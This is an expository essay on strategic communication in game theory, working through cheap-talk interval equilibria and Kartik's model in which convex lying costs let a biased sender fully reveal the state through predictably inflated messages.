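# Can Convex Lying Costs Make a Biased Sender Reveal Everything?

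## Why does a biased sender not reveal everything when talk is free?

The study of strategic communication, a part of game theory, deals with advice from someone who knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different. A stock analyst knows a firm's prospects better than investors do, but may work for a bank that wants the firm's business. An academic adviser knows how good a student is, but also wants the student to get the job. The listeners understand these motives, and economists want to know how much of the speaker's knowledge still reaches them.

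Whether a biased adviser reveals everything depends on what lying costs him. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes two traditions that make opposite assumptions. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, both writing in 1981, assumed that an adviser may keep quiet but cannot lie. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, let him say anything at no cost. Economists call this second case cheap talk, in which messages are free and non-binding, and outsiders cannot verify them. Most real advisers can lie, but at a cost, such as a fine if an auditor catches them or the labour of falsifying accounts. The cost is convex if it rises more and more steeply as the lie grows, and convex costs can under some conditions lead a biased adviser to reveal everything he knows. This section starts with cheap talk because it is easiest to see what lying costs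 must achieve when there are none.

### The game

The sender learns the state t, a number between 0 and 1. The receiver knows only that every value of t is equally likely. The sender then sends a message m, the receiver reads it and takes an action a, and the game ends.

The receiver's payoff is −(a−t)², so he wants his action a to match the state t. Because his loss is quadratic, his best action after any message is the average of the states that could have produced it. The sender's payoff is −(a−t−b)², so he wants the action to be t + b, where b is his bias. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) illustrates this with spending on a public project. Both players want to spend more on a better project, but the sender always wants to spend a little more than the receiver does. With b = 0.1, the value used from here on, the sender wants to spend 0.6 on a project when the receiver's ideal is 0.5.

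Both players know the sender's bias b, and the sender knows that the receiver knows it. The receiver cannot commit to a rule that he will regret once he has read the message, and the sender cannot commit to a reporting policy. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, points out that letting either player commit makes more outcomes possible.

The usual solution concept for such games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In each state, the sender must send a message that does best for him, given how the receiver responds to messages. After each message, the receiver must take the action that does best for him, given what he then believes about the state. And those beliefs must be the ones that a correct statistician would hold who knew the sender's strategy. (For messages that the sender never sends, the statistician has nothing to go on, and the concept leaves beliefs open.)

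In a fully revealing, or separating, equilibrium, the sender sends a different message in each state, so the receiver learns the state t exactly. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender sends the same message in several states, and the receiver cannot tell them apart. The extreme case is babbling, in which the message is unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores it. Babbling is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, even when both players want the same thing, because the sender has no reason to be informative if the receiver ignores the message, and the receiver has no reason to listen if the message is uninformative.

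### Why full revelation fails

Suppose that the receiver believes every message, so that a = m.

In state t the sender then earns −(m − t − b)².

If the receiver believes every message, a sender who observes state t does best by sending m = t + b, where b is his bias. The message "t" then no longer comes from state t, so the receiver is wrong to believe it.

The argument holds even if the receiver does not take words at face value. Suppose the players agree on any code in which each state has its own signal, and the receiver infers the state from the signal and acts on it. The sender in state 0.5 can then send the signal for 0.6 and get the action he likes best. Discounting does not help either, because the sender can always exaggerate by 0.1 more than the discount without penalty. If the receiver subtracts 0.1 from every claim, for example, the sender adds 0.2.

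It matters that t can take any value on a continuous scale. Wolitzky works through a game with only four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. Under full revelation, the sender in state 0 would miss his favourite action by 3/16. He would miss it by only 1/16 if he posed as state 1/4, so he lies. With a bias below 1/8, even the smallest lie would leave the action further from his favourite than the truth would, so full revelation survives. The coarse scale prevents the sender from exaggerating slightly. If the grid becomes finer while the bias stays fixed, full revelation eventually fails.

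### What still gets through

The sender can still reveal some information. Of any two actions that the receiver takes in equilibrium, the sender prefers the one closer to t + b. So he is indifferent between them at some cutoff state, prefers the lower action below it, and prefers the higher action above it. The states therefore divide into intervals, and the receiver learns only which interval the state is in.

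The two actions also cannot lie close together. The lower action is an average of states at or below the cutoff, so it cannot exceed the cutoff. The indifferent sender's favourite action lies b above the cutoff and exactly halfway between the two actions. It follows that the actions are at least 2b apart, and only a finite number of them fit on a scale from 0 to 1. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of the game has this interval form, for a much wider class of payoffs than the quadratic ones used here. (Their existence proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired; the theorem itself stands.)

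With equally likely states and quadratic payoffs one can say exactly how long the intervals are. Write the cutoffs as t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. After learning the interval, the receiver acts at its midpoint. The sender at cutoff tₙ must find the midpoints on either side equally far from his favourite action tₙ + b:

(tₙ + b) − (tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 = (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2 − (tₙ + b)

Rearranged, this is

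(tₙ₊₁ − tₙ) = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The upper interval's midpoint must lie 2b further from the cutoff between them than the lower interval's midpoint does, and each midpoint is half its interval's length from that cutoff. So the sender's messages become vaguer higher up the scale, which is the direction in which the receiver has reason to distrust him.

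If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N−1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N−1) is less than 1.

At b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so there can be at most two. Solving 2ℓ + 0.4 = 1 gives ℓ = 0.3. The sender in effect says "low" when t is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A sender whose state is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so he is indifferent between the two messages.

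The receiver's expected loss is the variance that remains after the message. An interval of length L has variance L²/12 and occurs with probability L, so the loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Without any message it would be 1/12, or about 0.083. In every equilibrium, the sender's expected loss exceeds the receiver's by b², as Wolitzky notes, so it is about 0.041 here.

Under full revelation, by contrast, the receiver would lose nothing and the sender only 0.01. Before he learns t, the sender would much prefer full revelation. But once he knows t, he has an incentive to exaggerate it slightly, the receiver allows for this, and the resulting vague messages hurt them both. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, describe the bias as "self-defeating" for this reason. The receiver's action is right on average, so the sender does not even get a higher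 action on average.

A second interval is possible only when b is less than 1/4. At or above that, the only outcome is babbling, in which no information passes. A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15 and a receiver's loss of about 0.016. A bias of 0.01 allows seven and reduces the loss to about 0.003. The number of intervals is finite for any nonzero bias.

At b = 0.1 the players could also babble, so there is more than one equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel showed, under a further assumption that this example satisfies, that the equilibrium with the most intervals is better for both players before the sender learns the state. Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel later proposed a test that favors the same equilibrium. It requires that the sender in the lowest state not wish he could prove his state to the receiver. Babbling fails this test because the sender in state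 0 wants an action of 0.1 and gets 0.5, whereas proving his state would get him 0. The equilibrium with two intervals passes because it gives him 0.15, which he prefers to 0.

### Words without a fixed meaning

"Low" and "high" are arbitrary labels. The sender could instead say "0.15" and "0.65", or "the state is below 0.3" and "the state is above 0.3". He could even say "0.9" for the low interval and "0.2" for the high one, provided that the receiver knew the code. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, states that if we swap the messages of a cheap-talk equilibrium one-to-one and the receiver's interpretation changes to match, the result is also an equilibrium, with the same actions in the same states. The same outcome can therefore come from statements that are honest but vague, or from statements that are false in every state.

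Cheap talk therefore does not explain why people exaggerate in a predictable direction. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, describes Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who between 1999 and 2001 gave no Internet stock either of the two worst grades on a five-point scale. He kept up a favourable public rating of one firm while criticising it to colleagues by e-mail. The interval equilibria account for some of this behaviour, because they contain what Crawford calls "intentional vagueness". They do not explain why senders misstate things in the direction that would push a gullible receiver where they want him, because in a cheap-talk model "buy" could equally well mean "sell".

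A message can exaggerate only if it has a literal meaning that does not depend on the equilibrium. The simplest way to give it one is to put messages on the same scale as states and read m as "the state is m". Even then, the players need not use messages literally. A shared language makes it possible to identify a lie, but if lying is free, the sender has no reason to avoid it.

Sobel distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement whose accepted meaning excludes what the speaker believes to be true, regardless of how the audience interprets it. Deception depends on the audience, because a message deceives if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. A seller who overstates his goods to buyers who know how much sellers overstate is lying but deceives nobody, which is called puffery. A sender can also deceive with a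 true statement that leaves out the important part.

In a fully revealing equilibrium the receiver learns the state, so there is no deception even if every message is a lie. With pooling, a message can harm the receiver without deceiving him, as Sobel defines these terms. For example, a sender with b = 0.1 says "high" when the state is 0.31, and the receiver chooses 0.65. The message "low" would have led the receiver to choose 0.15, which is closer to 0.31, so "high" harms him. It doesn't deceive him, because "low" would have made him rule out the true state.

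Kartik and colleagues define deception differently from Sobel. They count only inducing false beliefs for one's own advantage, which cannot happen in ordinary equilibrium, whereas deception in Sobel's sense can occur between perfectly rational players. Sobel's definition seems more useful in games with pooling. The choice doesn't matter for full revelation, because under either definition a rational receiver who learns the state has not been deceived.

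### A price on the gap between word and fact

The remaining step is to make the literal sense matter to the sender. Kartik does this by subtracting a lying cost kC(m,t) from his payoff. The function C depends on the message and on the true state. In the standard case it is smallest when m equals t, and each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. The number k, the cost intensity, scales the whole thing, and k = 0 gives back the cheap-talk game. With C equal to (m−t)² and k = 1, the sender's payoff in the running example becomes

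−(a − t − 0.1)² − (m − t)²,

while the receiver's stays as it was. The cost does not depend on what the receiver believes. The sender pays as much for a lie that everybody sees through as for one that works.

Messages now have literal meanings, so we can measure how far a sender departs from the truth. He tells the truth if he sends m = t and inflates his message if m is higher than t. A sender who tells the truth in every state fully reveals the state, but a sender who inflates can do so too. Suppose that he overstated by 0.3 in every state. All his messages would be false, but a receiver who knew this would subtract 0.3 and learn t exactly.

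The difference between truth-telling and full revelation matters because a quadratic lying cost does not make the sender tell the truth. If the receiver believed every message, the sender would choose his overstatement x = m − t to minimize (x − 0.1)² + x², which gives x = 0.05, half of what he would add if lying were free. He still lies because the cost of a small lie is much smaller than the gain. Such a cost can support full revelation through inflated messages, as Kartik and colleagues proved for states with no upper limit.

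## How does a convex lying cost make a biased sender reveal the state?

If the receiver believes every message, a sender who overstates the state by x loses (x − b)² + kx², which is smallest at x = b/(1+k). With b = 0.1, this gives the 0.05 found above when k = 1 and 0.01 when k = 9. Raising the cost intensity k makes the lie smaller but never removes it. Increasing x raises the sender's lying cost at the rate 2kx and reduces his loss from the action at the rate 2(b − x). At x = 0 these rates are 0 and 2b, so he always does better with a small lie than with the truth.

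A trusting receiver therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium. He would act 0.05 too high in every state, and since he knows b and k, he could calculate the error and correct for it.

### Exaggeration and discount

Suppose that the receiver does correct for it, and subtracts some fixed discount d from every message. The sender now minimises (x − d − b)² + kx², which gives

x = (b + d)/(1 + k).

If the receiver subtracts 0.05, the sender overstates by 0.075. If the receiver then subtracts 0.075, the sender overstates by 0.0875. As the receiver keeps adjusting to match, the overstatement rises to 0.094 and approaches 0.1, with the remaining distance halving each time. It also approaches 0.1 from above. If the receiver starts by subtracting 0.3, the sender overstates by 0.2, then 0.15, then 0.125. The process stops at 0.1, because there the receiver subtracts exactly what the sender adds. For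 other values of b and k, it stops at b/k.

With k = 0 the formula becomes x = b + d. This is the cheap-talk case, in which the sender always exaggerates by b more than the discount, so the process never stops.

The sender overstates by 0.1 and no more because a larger lie would add more to his lying cost than he would gain from the higher action. When the receiver corrects for the overstatement, the action equals t, which is 0.1 below the sender's favourite. Raising the message slightly would then benefit him at the rate 2b = 0.2 and raise his lying cost at the rate 2k × 0.1 = 0.2. Kartik and colleagues give the intuition for their result that, once the message is inflated enough, the extra lying cost exactly offsets the gain from a more favourable action. Convexity matters because the rate of gain stays at 2b, while the rate of cost starts at zero and grows with the lie until the two are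 equal.

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, studied a related model where the state can be any real number and the sender always prefers a higher action. They proved that this kind of back-and-forth converges to the same equilibrium whether the receiver starts by believing every report or by ignoring them all. Their result concerns a calculation that players could carry out, and does not show that real people would take these steps.

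### The trouble at the bottom of the scale

If the state could be any number, there would be a fully revealing equilibrium in which the sender always overstates it by b/k. But in the running example the state cannot be below 0, so always overstating by b/k is no longer an equilibrium.

Under the constant rule, a sender in state 0 says "0.1", the receiver subtracts 0.1, and the action is 0. If the sender says "0" instead, the receiver cannot infer a state below 0, because none exists. At worst the receiver still takes action 0, and the sender saves his whole lying cost of 0.01, so the sender has no reason to exaggerate in the lowest state.

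A sender in a slightly higher state, such as t = 0.01, does have a reason to exaggerate. If saying "0.01" identified him, a sender in state 0 would copy him. The lying cost would be only 0.01² = 0.0001, while the loss from the action would fall from 0.01 to 0.0081, a gain of 0.0019. To prevent this, the message sent in state 0.01 must be at least √0.0019, or about 0.044, which is more than four times the true value. The same reasoning applies between every state and the states just below it, and pushes all the messages up.

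The overstatement must therefore start at zero and grow. To find out how fast it grows, we need a rule that gives the message for every state.

### The message rule

Let ρ(t) be the message the sender sends in state t, and suppose ρ rises with t, so that each message comes from only one state. The receiver knows ρ, so when he sees the message ρ(s), he concludes that the state is s and takes the action s.

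The sender's choice of message then amounts to choosing which state s to pass himself off as. If the true state is t, his loss is

(s − t − b)² + k(ρ(s) − t)².

The first term is the distance between the action and his favourite, and the second is the lying cost. The rule is an equilibrium if he does best with s = t in every state. As s rises, the loss changes at the rate

2(s − t − b) + 2kρ′(s)(ρ(s) − t),

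where ρ′ is the slope of the message rule. At s = t this must be zero, which gives

ρ′(t) = b / [k(ρ(t) − t)].

Multiplying out the equation gives b = kρ′(t)(ρ(t) − t). The left side is half the rate at which the sender gains if the receiver thinks the state is slightly higher than it is. The right side is half the rate at which his lying cost grows if he sends the message that belongs to that slightly higher state. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) interprets the corresponding equation in its model the same way, as comparing the marginal cost of mimicking a slightly higher type with the marginal benefit.

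The equation also shows that the sender must exaggerate in every state above the lowest. The gain b is positive and ρ is increasing, so ρ(t) − t must be positive. If he were telling the truth or understating, a slightly higher message would add nothing to his lying cost, and he would send it. Kartik proved for a much wider class of payoffs that wherever messages rise with the state and each state has its own message, the sender claims more than he would to a receiver who already knew the state.

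### Solving the equation

Write v for the size of the lie, ρ(t) − t. Its slope is ρ′(t) − 1, so the equation becomes

v′ = (b/k − v)/v.

The lie therefore grows as long as it is below b/k, and it grows more slowly the closer it gets. Integrating from v = 0 at t = 0 gives the solution that Kartik and colleagues worked out as an example:

t = −v − (b/k) ln(1 − vk/b).

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as v approaches b/k, so t goes to infinity. The lie never quite reaches b/k in any state. For the running example, b/k = 0.1, and the solution gives these values:

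| State t | Message ρ(t) | Lie v | Slope of the message rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.0005 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.099 | 1.01 |
| very high | t + 0.1 | 0.1 (limit) | 1 |

Near the bottom, the lies are small and stretching one adds little to the lying cost, so messages have to be far apart to keep the sender in one state from copying the message of a neighbouring state. The slope of 10 in the second row means that the messages for two states 0.001 apart are about 0.01 apart. Higher up, stretching a lie adds much more to the lying cost, and messages need to be hardly further apart than the states. From about t = 0.36 the sender adds 0.1, give or take one per cent, so the constant overstatement was nearly right for most of the scale.

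The curve depends on the bias b and the cost intensity k only through the ratio b/k. If b and k both double, every message stays the same. If b/k is ten times as large, every state and message on the curve is multiplied by ten.

The receiver's side of the equilibrium is even simpler. Because the message m is t + v, the solution can be turned round to give his discount directly:

v = (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)).

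In the running example, the receiver subtracts 0.039 from a message of 0.05, 0.095 from a message of 0.3, and almost exactly 0.1 from any message above 0.5. A receiver who knows b and k can use this formula to recover the true state from any message.

The equilibrium requires that the sender be free to name numbers above the highest state. If the state lies between 0 and 1, the sender in state 1 has to say "1.1", so capping messages at 1 would break the equilibrium for the highest states. If he says something above 1.1, the receiver can take the state to be 1, so he gains nothing and incurs a higher lying cost.

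Second, the equation has other solutions, with ρ(0) above 0, and Kartik and colleagues note that they can be equilibria too. In these, a sender in state 0 sends a positive message, though he could avoid his lying cost by sending "0" instead. To deter him, the receiver would have to answer "0" with an action above 0.2, which means treating the lowest possible claim as evidence of a fairly high state. The equilibrium that starts at ρ(0) = 0 needs no such belief. Economists call it the least-cost separating equilibrium, or the Riley outcome, because the sender in the lowest state bears no lying cost.

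### Does it pay to copy a distant state?

The equation only ensures that the sender does not want to imitate a state slightly above or below his own. He might still gain by imitating a distant state, such as the one whose action he likes best.

He does not, and in the quadratic case the proof takes two lines. The loss from posing as state s changes at the rate 2(s − t − b) + 2kρ′(s)(ρ(s) − t). Split ρ(s) − t into the lie ρ(s) − s and the distance s − t. By the equation for state s, kρ′(s)(ρ(s) − s) equals b, which cancels the −b in the first bracket. What remains is

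2(s − t)(1 + kρ′(s)).

This is negative when s is below t and positive when s is above t. The sender's loss therefore falls steadily until s reaches the true state and keeps rising after that, so no jump of any length can help. This happens because the same message is a bigger lie for a sender in a lower state, so exaggerating further adds more to that sender's lying cost. Economists call this the single-crossing condition, and Kartik and colleagues use a general version of it to rule out distant jumps for other payoffs.

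The table below shows some of the options of a sender in state 0.14, whose favourite action is 0.24.

| Message | Receiver's action | Loss from the action | Lying cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (the truth) | 0.065 | 0.0307 | 0 | 0.0307 |
| 0.20 | 0.114 | 0.0160 | 0.0036 | 0.0196 |
| 0.23 (equilibrium) | 0.140 | 0.0100 | 0.0081 | 0.0181 |
| 0.26 | 0.167 | 0.0053 | 0.0144 | 0.0197 |
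| 0.34 | 0.243 | 0.0000 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |

A message of 0.34 gets the sender almost exactly the action he wants, but his lying cost is then 0.04, more than twice his total loss in equilibrium.

### Why honesty does not pay

The first row of the table may be the most surprising. The sender could truthfully say "0.14" and incur no lying cost. But the receiver expects inflated messages, so he subtracts 0.075 from any message of that size and concludes that the state is 0.065. The sender avoids a lying cost of 0.0081 but loses about 0.021 because the action is lower. Kartik makes the same point about his own model, in which a sender who told the truth would be taken for a lower type than he is.

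In high states, honesty hurts the sender even more. The receiver subtracts b/k from an honest report, so the action ends up b + b/k below the sender's favourite. His loss is (1 + 1/k) times his equilibrium loss, which is twice as much at k = 1 and eleven times as much at k = 0.1. A weak lying cost thus discourages honesty in two ways. It penalizes lies less, and because everybody tells larger ones, the receiver subtracts more from a true statement.

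The sender exaggerates because the receiver discounts the report, and the receiver discounts it because the sender exaggerates, so neither can stop alone. If the receiver stopped discounting, he would overestimate every state except the lowest.

Economists had noticed this trap before anyone added lying costs to the cheap-talk game. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, studied managers who care about their company's share price and can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by neglecting clients or charging prices that drive customers away. The cost is convex because the first dollar brought forward costs only the ordinary rate of interest, but after that the managers have to give up better and better investments. Stein showed that managers inflate earnings even when the market is not systematically fooled, contrary to Michael Jensen's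 argument that wasting good investments in an efficient market would only lower the share price. Investors subtract the inflation they expect from whatever earnings they see. They would do this even to a manager who reported his natural earnings, so he inflates them.

Stein compares the managers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. They would prefer a world with no inflation and no discount, but it could not last, because if investors expected honest earnings, each manager would have a reason to inflate them. His managers are not quite senders in the sense used here, as they do not know the firm's lasting earning power any better than the investors do. But the argument about the discount holds without that private knowledge, because it requires only that the audience cannot see how much a particular speaker has inflated and so applies the same correction to all of them.

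Sobel calls a sender's behaviour a charade if the sender would act differently facing a receiver who already knew the state. With lying costs, a sender would tell an informed receiver the truth, because a lie would gain him nothing. His exaggeration in equilibrium is therefore a charade. Sobel calls a charade a bluff if it also deceives. The exaggeration is not a bluff, because the receiver learns the state.

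By contrast, the honest message would deceive the receiver by Sobel's definition. If the sender in state 0.14 says "0.14", the receiver believes something false, when "0.23" would have led him to the truth. Bertomeu and Cheynel likewise observe that a literally true message can mislead a receiver who expects bias.

### The general result

The mechanism does not depend on the running example's quadratic payoffs. Kartik and colleagues allow any payoff that depends on the true state, the state the receiver infers and the message, provided its shape meets certain conditions. Their Theorem 2 covers a range of states with a lowest state but no highest one. If the sender in the lowest state sends the message he would send to an informed receiver, there is exactly one fully revealing equilibrium in which messages vary smoothly with the state. In that equilibrium, messages rise with the state, and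 in every state but the lowest the sender claims more than he would to an informed receiver. With lying costs, this means he claims more than the truth. The theorem implies that a fully revealing equilibrium exists for every cost intensity k above zero.

The message rule has infinite slope at the start of the curve, so the usual theorems about differential equations do not apply there. The proof therefore solves for the state as a function of the message, which has zero slope at that point, and then inverts the solution. Next, it shows that the curve continues forever. The curve could stop only by falling back to the line of true messages or by going to infinity at a finite state. It cannot fall back, because near the line the marginal lying cost is so small that the curve must rise very steeply, which pushes it away again. It cannot go to infinity at a finite state, because far above the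 line the marginal lying cost is large, so the curve cannot be steep there. The last step is to rule out distant jumps, as in the quadratic example.

A tiny lying cost is enough because lies can grow. Under a quadratic cost, the rate at which stretching a lie becomes more expensive is 2k times the size of the lie. Even if k is minute, this passes any given number once the lie is large enough. The weaker the cost, the bigger the lies needed to reach that point. With b = 0.1, the sizes compare as follows:

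| Cost intensity k | Lie to a trusting receiver, b/(1+k) | Equilibrium lie in high states, b/k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 10 |

A sender who faces a trusting receiver never overstates by more than his bias, because beyond that point the action would be higher than he wants. This limit does not apply in equilibrium. At k = 0.01, a sender with a bias of 0.1 overstates by nearly 10 in high states, and the receiver still learns the exact state. At k = 0, the equilibrium condition becomes b = 0, which no message rule can satisfy because the sender is biased. Full revelation is therefore possible at every positive cost intensity but not at zero.

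The theorem does not rule out other equilibria. Kartik and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria with pooling can also exist, at least in special cases. For a related game in which some receivers are credulous, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani found that interval equilibria like those of cheap talk still exist if there are few enough credulous receivers. These equilibria rely on somewhat implausible beliefs about unsent messages. Kartik and colleagues suggest that a stricter test of such beliefs would eliminate all but the fully revealing equilibria, but they do not prove it.

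### Probabilities drop out

The equation for ρ does not depend on how likely the various states are. Kartik and colleagues assume only that every state on the scale is possible. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) states the equation for any smooth convex cost that depends on the size of the misreport, again without the probabilities. In this version, the marginal lying cost times the slope of the message rule equals the sender's gain from a slightly higher action times the rate at which the receiver's best action rises with the state.

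In cheap talk, the prior probabilities of the states matter because the receiver acts on the average of the states in an interval. If high states became more likely, his response to "high" would go up, the sender at the cutoff would no longer be indifferent, and the cutoff would have to move. With full revelation, the receiver has nothing to average, since only one state could have produced the message he sees.

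So a sender who observes 0.36 claims "0.46" whether such states are common or rare, and the receiver infers 0.36 in both cases. The two players can disagree about the probabilities, as long as both consider the same states possible and know b and k.

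## Which properties must the cost function have?

So far the lying cost has been quadratic, which makes the algebra easy, but other shapes are possible. A fine may be proportional to the misstatement or capped by law, and a person with scruples may care more about whether they lie than about how big the lie is.

### The standard conditions

C(m,t) is the cost of sending message m in state t, and C₁ is the marginal cost, the rate at which C rises with the message. The marginal cost changes at rate C₁₁ as the message rises and at rate C₁₂ as the state rises. Kartik and colleagues assume that lying costs satisfy C₁(t,t) = 0, C₁₁ > 0 and C₁₂ < 0.

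Given convexity, C₁(t,t) = 0 means that the truth minimizes the sender's cost. The sender can still reveal the state when this condition fails. Suppose that a profession expects modesty, so that the cost is (m − t + 0.3)² and the cost-minimizing message is t − 0.3. In high states the sender then sends t − 0.2, which is 0.1 above that message and 0.2 below the truth. The receiver adds 0.2 and learns the state. The general theorem guarantees that the sender claims more than his cost-minimizing message, so he overstates the truth only if the truth minimizes his cost. Kartik assumes even less in his own model. The cost-minimizing message must not fall as the state rises, and in the highest state it must be the truth. He makes the second assumption mainly for convenience.

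C₁₁ > 0 is strict convexity, and C₁₂ < 0 is the single-crossing condition. If the cost depends only on the gap between message and state, C(m,t) = c(m − t), then C₁₁ = c″ and C₁₂ = −c″, so the two conditions are equivalent. This is because raising the state by 0.1 shrinks the lie as much as lowering the message by 0.1 does.

When the cost depends on something other than the gap between message and state, C₁₂ can be negative without the cost being convex in the message. Suppose states run from 1 upward and the cost is (ln m − ln t)², so that reporting 10 as 20 has the same cost as reporting 100 as 200. Then C₁₂ = −2/(mt), which is negative everywhere, but the cost stops being convex in the message once the message exceeds about 2.7 times the state. A fully revealing equilibrium still exists, but the ratio of message to state grows without bound as the state rises.

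In that example the marginal cost of raising the message falls towards zero for very large lies. The general theorem of Kartik and colleagues excludes this by requiring the marginal cost to exceed some positive number wherever the cost does not bend upward. This keeps messages finite, because the slope of the message rule is the gain divided by the marginal cost. Strictly convex costs that depend on the gap meet the condition, because every lie larger than 0.01 has a higher marginal cost than a lie of 0.01. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The ratio cost violates it and still permits full revelation, because the total cost keeps growing with the message even as the marginal cost falls.

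### When there is no lowest state

Kartik and colleagues need further conditions on the cost function if the state can be any number, positive or negative. Their example is an expert who reports a terrorist group's position on an ideological scale with no natural end. There is no lowest state from which to start the message rule, and a rule that works for high states may not extend to all lower ones.

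Their Theorem 3 adds a condition they call shape invariance. The sender's loss from the action must depend only on how far the action is from his favourite, and his lying cost only on how far the message is from the one that minimizes it. Both formulas must be the same in every state. Both losses must be smooth and strictly convex, but they need not be symmetric. For example, an action that is too low may hurt the sender more than one that is equally far above his favourite. The bias may vary with the state if it stays positive and below some limit. The marginal lying cost must grow without limit. Under these conditions there is a fully revealing equilibrium in which messages rise with the state, the sender uses every message, and he always sends a message higher than the cost-minimizing one.

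The requirement of unlimited marginal cost cannot simply be dropped. For example, the cost c(v) = 0.1(√(1 + v²) − 1), where v is the size of the lie, is smooth, strictly convex and lowest at the truth. But its marginal cost never reaches 0.1, while the marginal gain from being thought higher is 2b = 0.2, so the message must rise more than twice as fast as the state. If the states have no lower bound, the message therefore eventually meets the line m = t as the state decreases. The marginal cost is zero there, and the rule cannot continue. If the states start at 0, the same cost causes no trouble, because the curve begins there.

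Theorem 3 shows that such an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique. With the quadratic cost and k = 1, the constant overstatement of 0.1 is one equilibrium on the whole line. In another, the sender says "0.2" in state 0, about "−0.02" in state −1 and about "−0.26" in state −10. If the sender in state −10 sent a lower message, the receiver would infer a far lower state. The constant rule has the smallest lie in every state, and it is hard to see why players would settle on any other.

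### Which costs produce the plain truth?

From here on, any result not attributed to a named paper is a calculation for the running example, where the payoff from the action is quadratic.

Truth-telling is an equilibrium if the sender does not want to lie to a receiver who believes every message. By overstating by x he reduces his loss from the action from b² to (x − b)², so he gains 2bx − x². The cost must be at least this much for every x:

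c(x) ≥ 2bx − x².

The right-hand side is a parabola. When b = 0.1, it starts at zero with a slope of 0.2, peaks at 0.01 when x = 0.1, and returns to zero at x = 0.2. For larger x, the lie would raise the action so much that the sender would do better telling the truth even if lying had no cost. Any cost curve that stays on or above the parabola makes him honest.

A smooth convex cost cannot make a biased sender reveal everything, because its slope is zero at the truth. *Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026) uses the same property in a different setting. Bidders tell a seller what an object is worth to them before she chooses her auction, and each bears a small cost for lying. All bidders whose values exceed a threshold report the threshold itself. Because the cost is flat near the truth, a bidder just above the threshold earns more from the sale than the lie costs. Bidders below the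 threshold report their true values, because claiming the threshold value would incur a lying cost and earn them nothing. A smooth cost can thus produce exact honesty, but only where there is nothing to gain from a lie.

A cost proportional to the size of the lie, c(v) = rv, has a kink at the truth because even the smallest lie costs r per unit. It stays on or above the parabola if r is at least 2b, which is 0.2 here. A fixed cost F for any lie is well above the parabola for small lies but must also reach its peak, so F must be at least b², or 0.01. A concave cost such as q√v is an intermediate case that rises steeply at first and then flattens. The hardest lie for it to deter is 2b/3, or about 0.067, and it deters all lies if q is at least about 0.034.

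The lie that most tempts an honest sender depends on the shape of the lying cost. If the cost is proportional to the size of the lie, he is most tempted by a tiny lie. If the cost is fixed, he is most tempted by the lie that gets him exactly the action he wants, because a smaller lie would cost him just as much.

A similar threshold appears in the division of a bankrupt estate. In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026), claimants report what they are owed, the claims add up to more than the estate, and misreporting costs a fixed amount per unit. Whether every claimant does best by reporting the truth depends on the division rule only through its smallest and largest marginal gains, the rates at which a claimant's award rises with his claim. In the running example, the sender's marginal gain is largest at the truth, where it is 2b. However, the division rule is fixed in advance, whereas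 a receiver would change his response if he expected inflated messages.

The cost function does not have to penalize understatement. If the cost is v² for overstatements and zero for understatements, the message rule is the same as in the previous section's table. A sender who claims less than the rule prescribes saves some lying cost, but the receiver then infers a lower state, and the sender loses more from the lower action than he saves. An authority concerned only with upward-biased senders can therefore ignore reports that are too low.

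### What happens below the thresholds

A proportional cost that is too weak for honesty still produces full revelation if the states start at 0. The condition from the previous section, that the slope of the message rule times the marginal cost must equal the gain of 2b, becomes ρ′(t) × r = 2b. The solution that starts at zero is

m = 2bt/r.

At r = 0.1, the sender reports twice the true state, so he says "1" in state 0.5 and "2" in state 1, and the receiver halves what he hears. The sender cannot gain by posing as another state, however distant. If he is in state t and sends the message for state s, his loss is (s − t − b)² + 2bs − rt as long as the message is above t. This loss changes with s at the rate 2(s − t), so it is smallest at s = t. Once the message is below t, lowering it further moves the receiver's action further from the one the sender prefers and also raises his lying cost.

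The receiver thus recovers the state by dividing the claim by a constant instead of subtracting one from it. A proportional cost has the same marginal rate r for every lie. If r is below 2b, the marginal cost never rises to match the gain, and the lies grow with the state for as long as the scale continues. The lying cost is (2b − r)t, so at r = 0.1 it is 0.1 for a sender in state 1, ten times his loss from the action. Halving r to 0.05 makes him claim four times the true state and raises the cost to 0.15.

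If there is no lowest state, no smooth message rule reveals every state. The line m = 2bt/r is steeper than the line of true messages, so it crosses that line when extended downward, as happened with the saturating cost above.

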